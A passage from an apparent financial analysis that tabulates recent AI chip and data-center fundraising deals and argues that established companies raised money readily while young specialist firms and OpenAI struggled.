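| | SpaceX | about $40 billion for chips | closed at $44 billion, 8.28%, with 15% paid upfront |
| | Oracle | private credit for chips | outcome unclear |
| Frontier lab | Anthropic | shares | investors bought $81 billion |
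| | Anthropic | $63 billion for chips | agreed, with Broadcom's guarantee |
| | OpenAI | $20 billion of new funding | incomplete |
| Specialist cloud or data-center company | NextDC | A$1.1 billion of convertible notes | third fundraising since April |
| | Nscale | convertible notes | raised $3.36 billion |
| | CoreWeave | $2.6 billion for chips | borrowed at 11% |
| | Firmus | $5 billion of shares | withdrawn; sought $2–3 billion privately |
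| | Zankore | $3.1 billion for chips | banks unable to sell the loan on |
| | Fermi | loans for power equipment | borrowed at 12.3–16.9% |

Large, established companies generally got their money, although SpaceX paid a high price for it. Young specialist companies had the most trouble, especially those that had little revenue or relied on a promise another company had not yet finalized. Cape Fear Advisors drew a similar distinction between borrowers with support already in place and those still waiting for it.

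Firmus had contracts with Meta but still could not sell its shares at the price it wanted. Meta's contract with CoreWeave protected lenders, who needed only the agreed payments, but Firmus was asking shareholders to pay for growth far beyond the contracts it was already serving.

Firmus, Zankore and OpenAI were seeking a combined $28 billion or so in the deals that ran into trouble. Intel, Anthropic, SpaceX and Nscale raised about $211 billion in the deals listed above, including the $63 billion that Broadcom helped arrange. These figures cover only deals that became public, so they probably understate how often small companies were refused money.

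OpenAI fits the pattern least well. It is one of the best-known AI companies and has far more revenue than any of the specialists, yet it accounts for most of the $28 billion. Its difficulty also matters more for construction, because its computing commitments of about $750 billion are roughly 90 times as large as Firmus's Batam order. If OpenAI completes the round at a lower valuation, its investors will have objected to the price, as Firmus's apparently did. If it can't find enough buyers even at that valuation, Hock Tan's warning will apply to one of the two labs that Broadcom depends on most.
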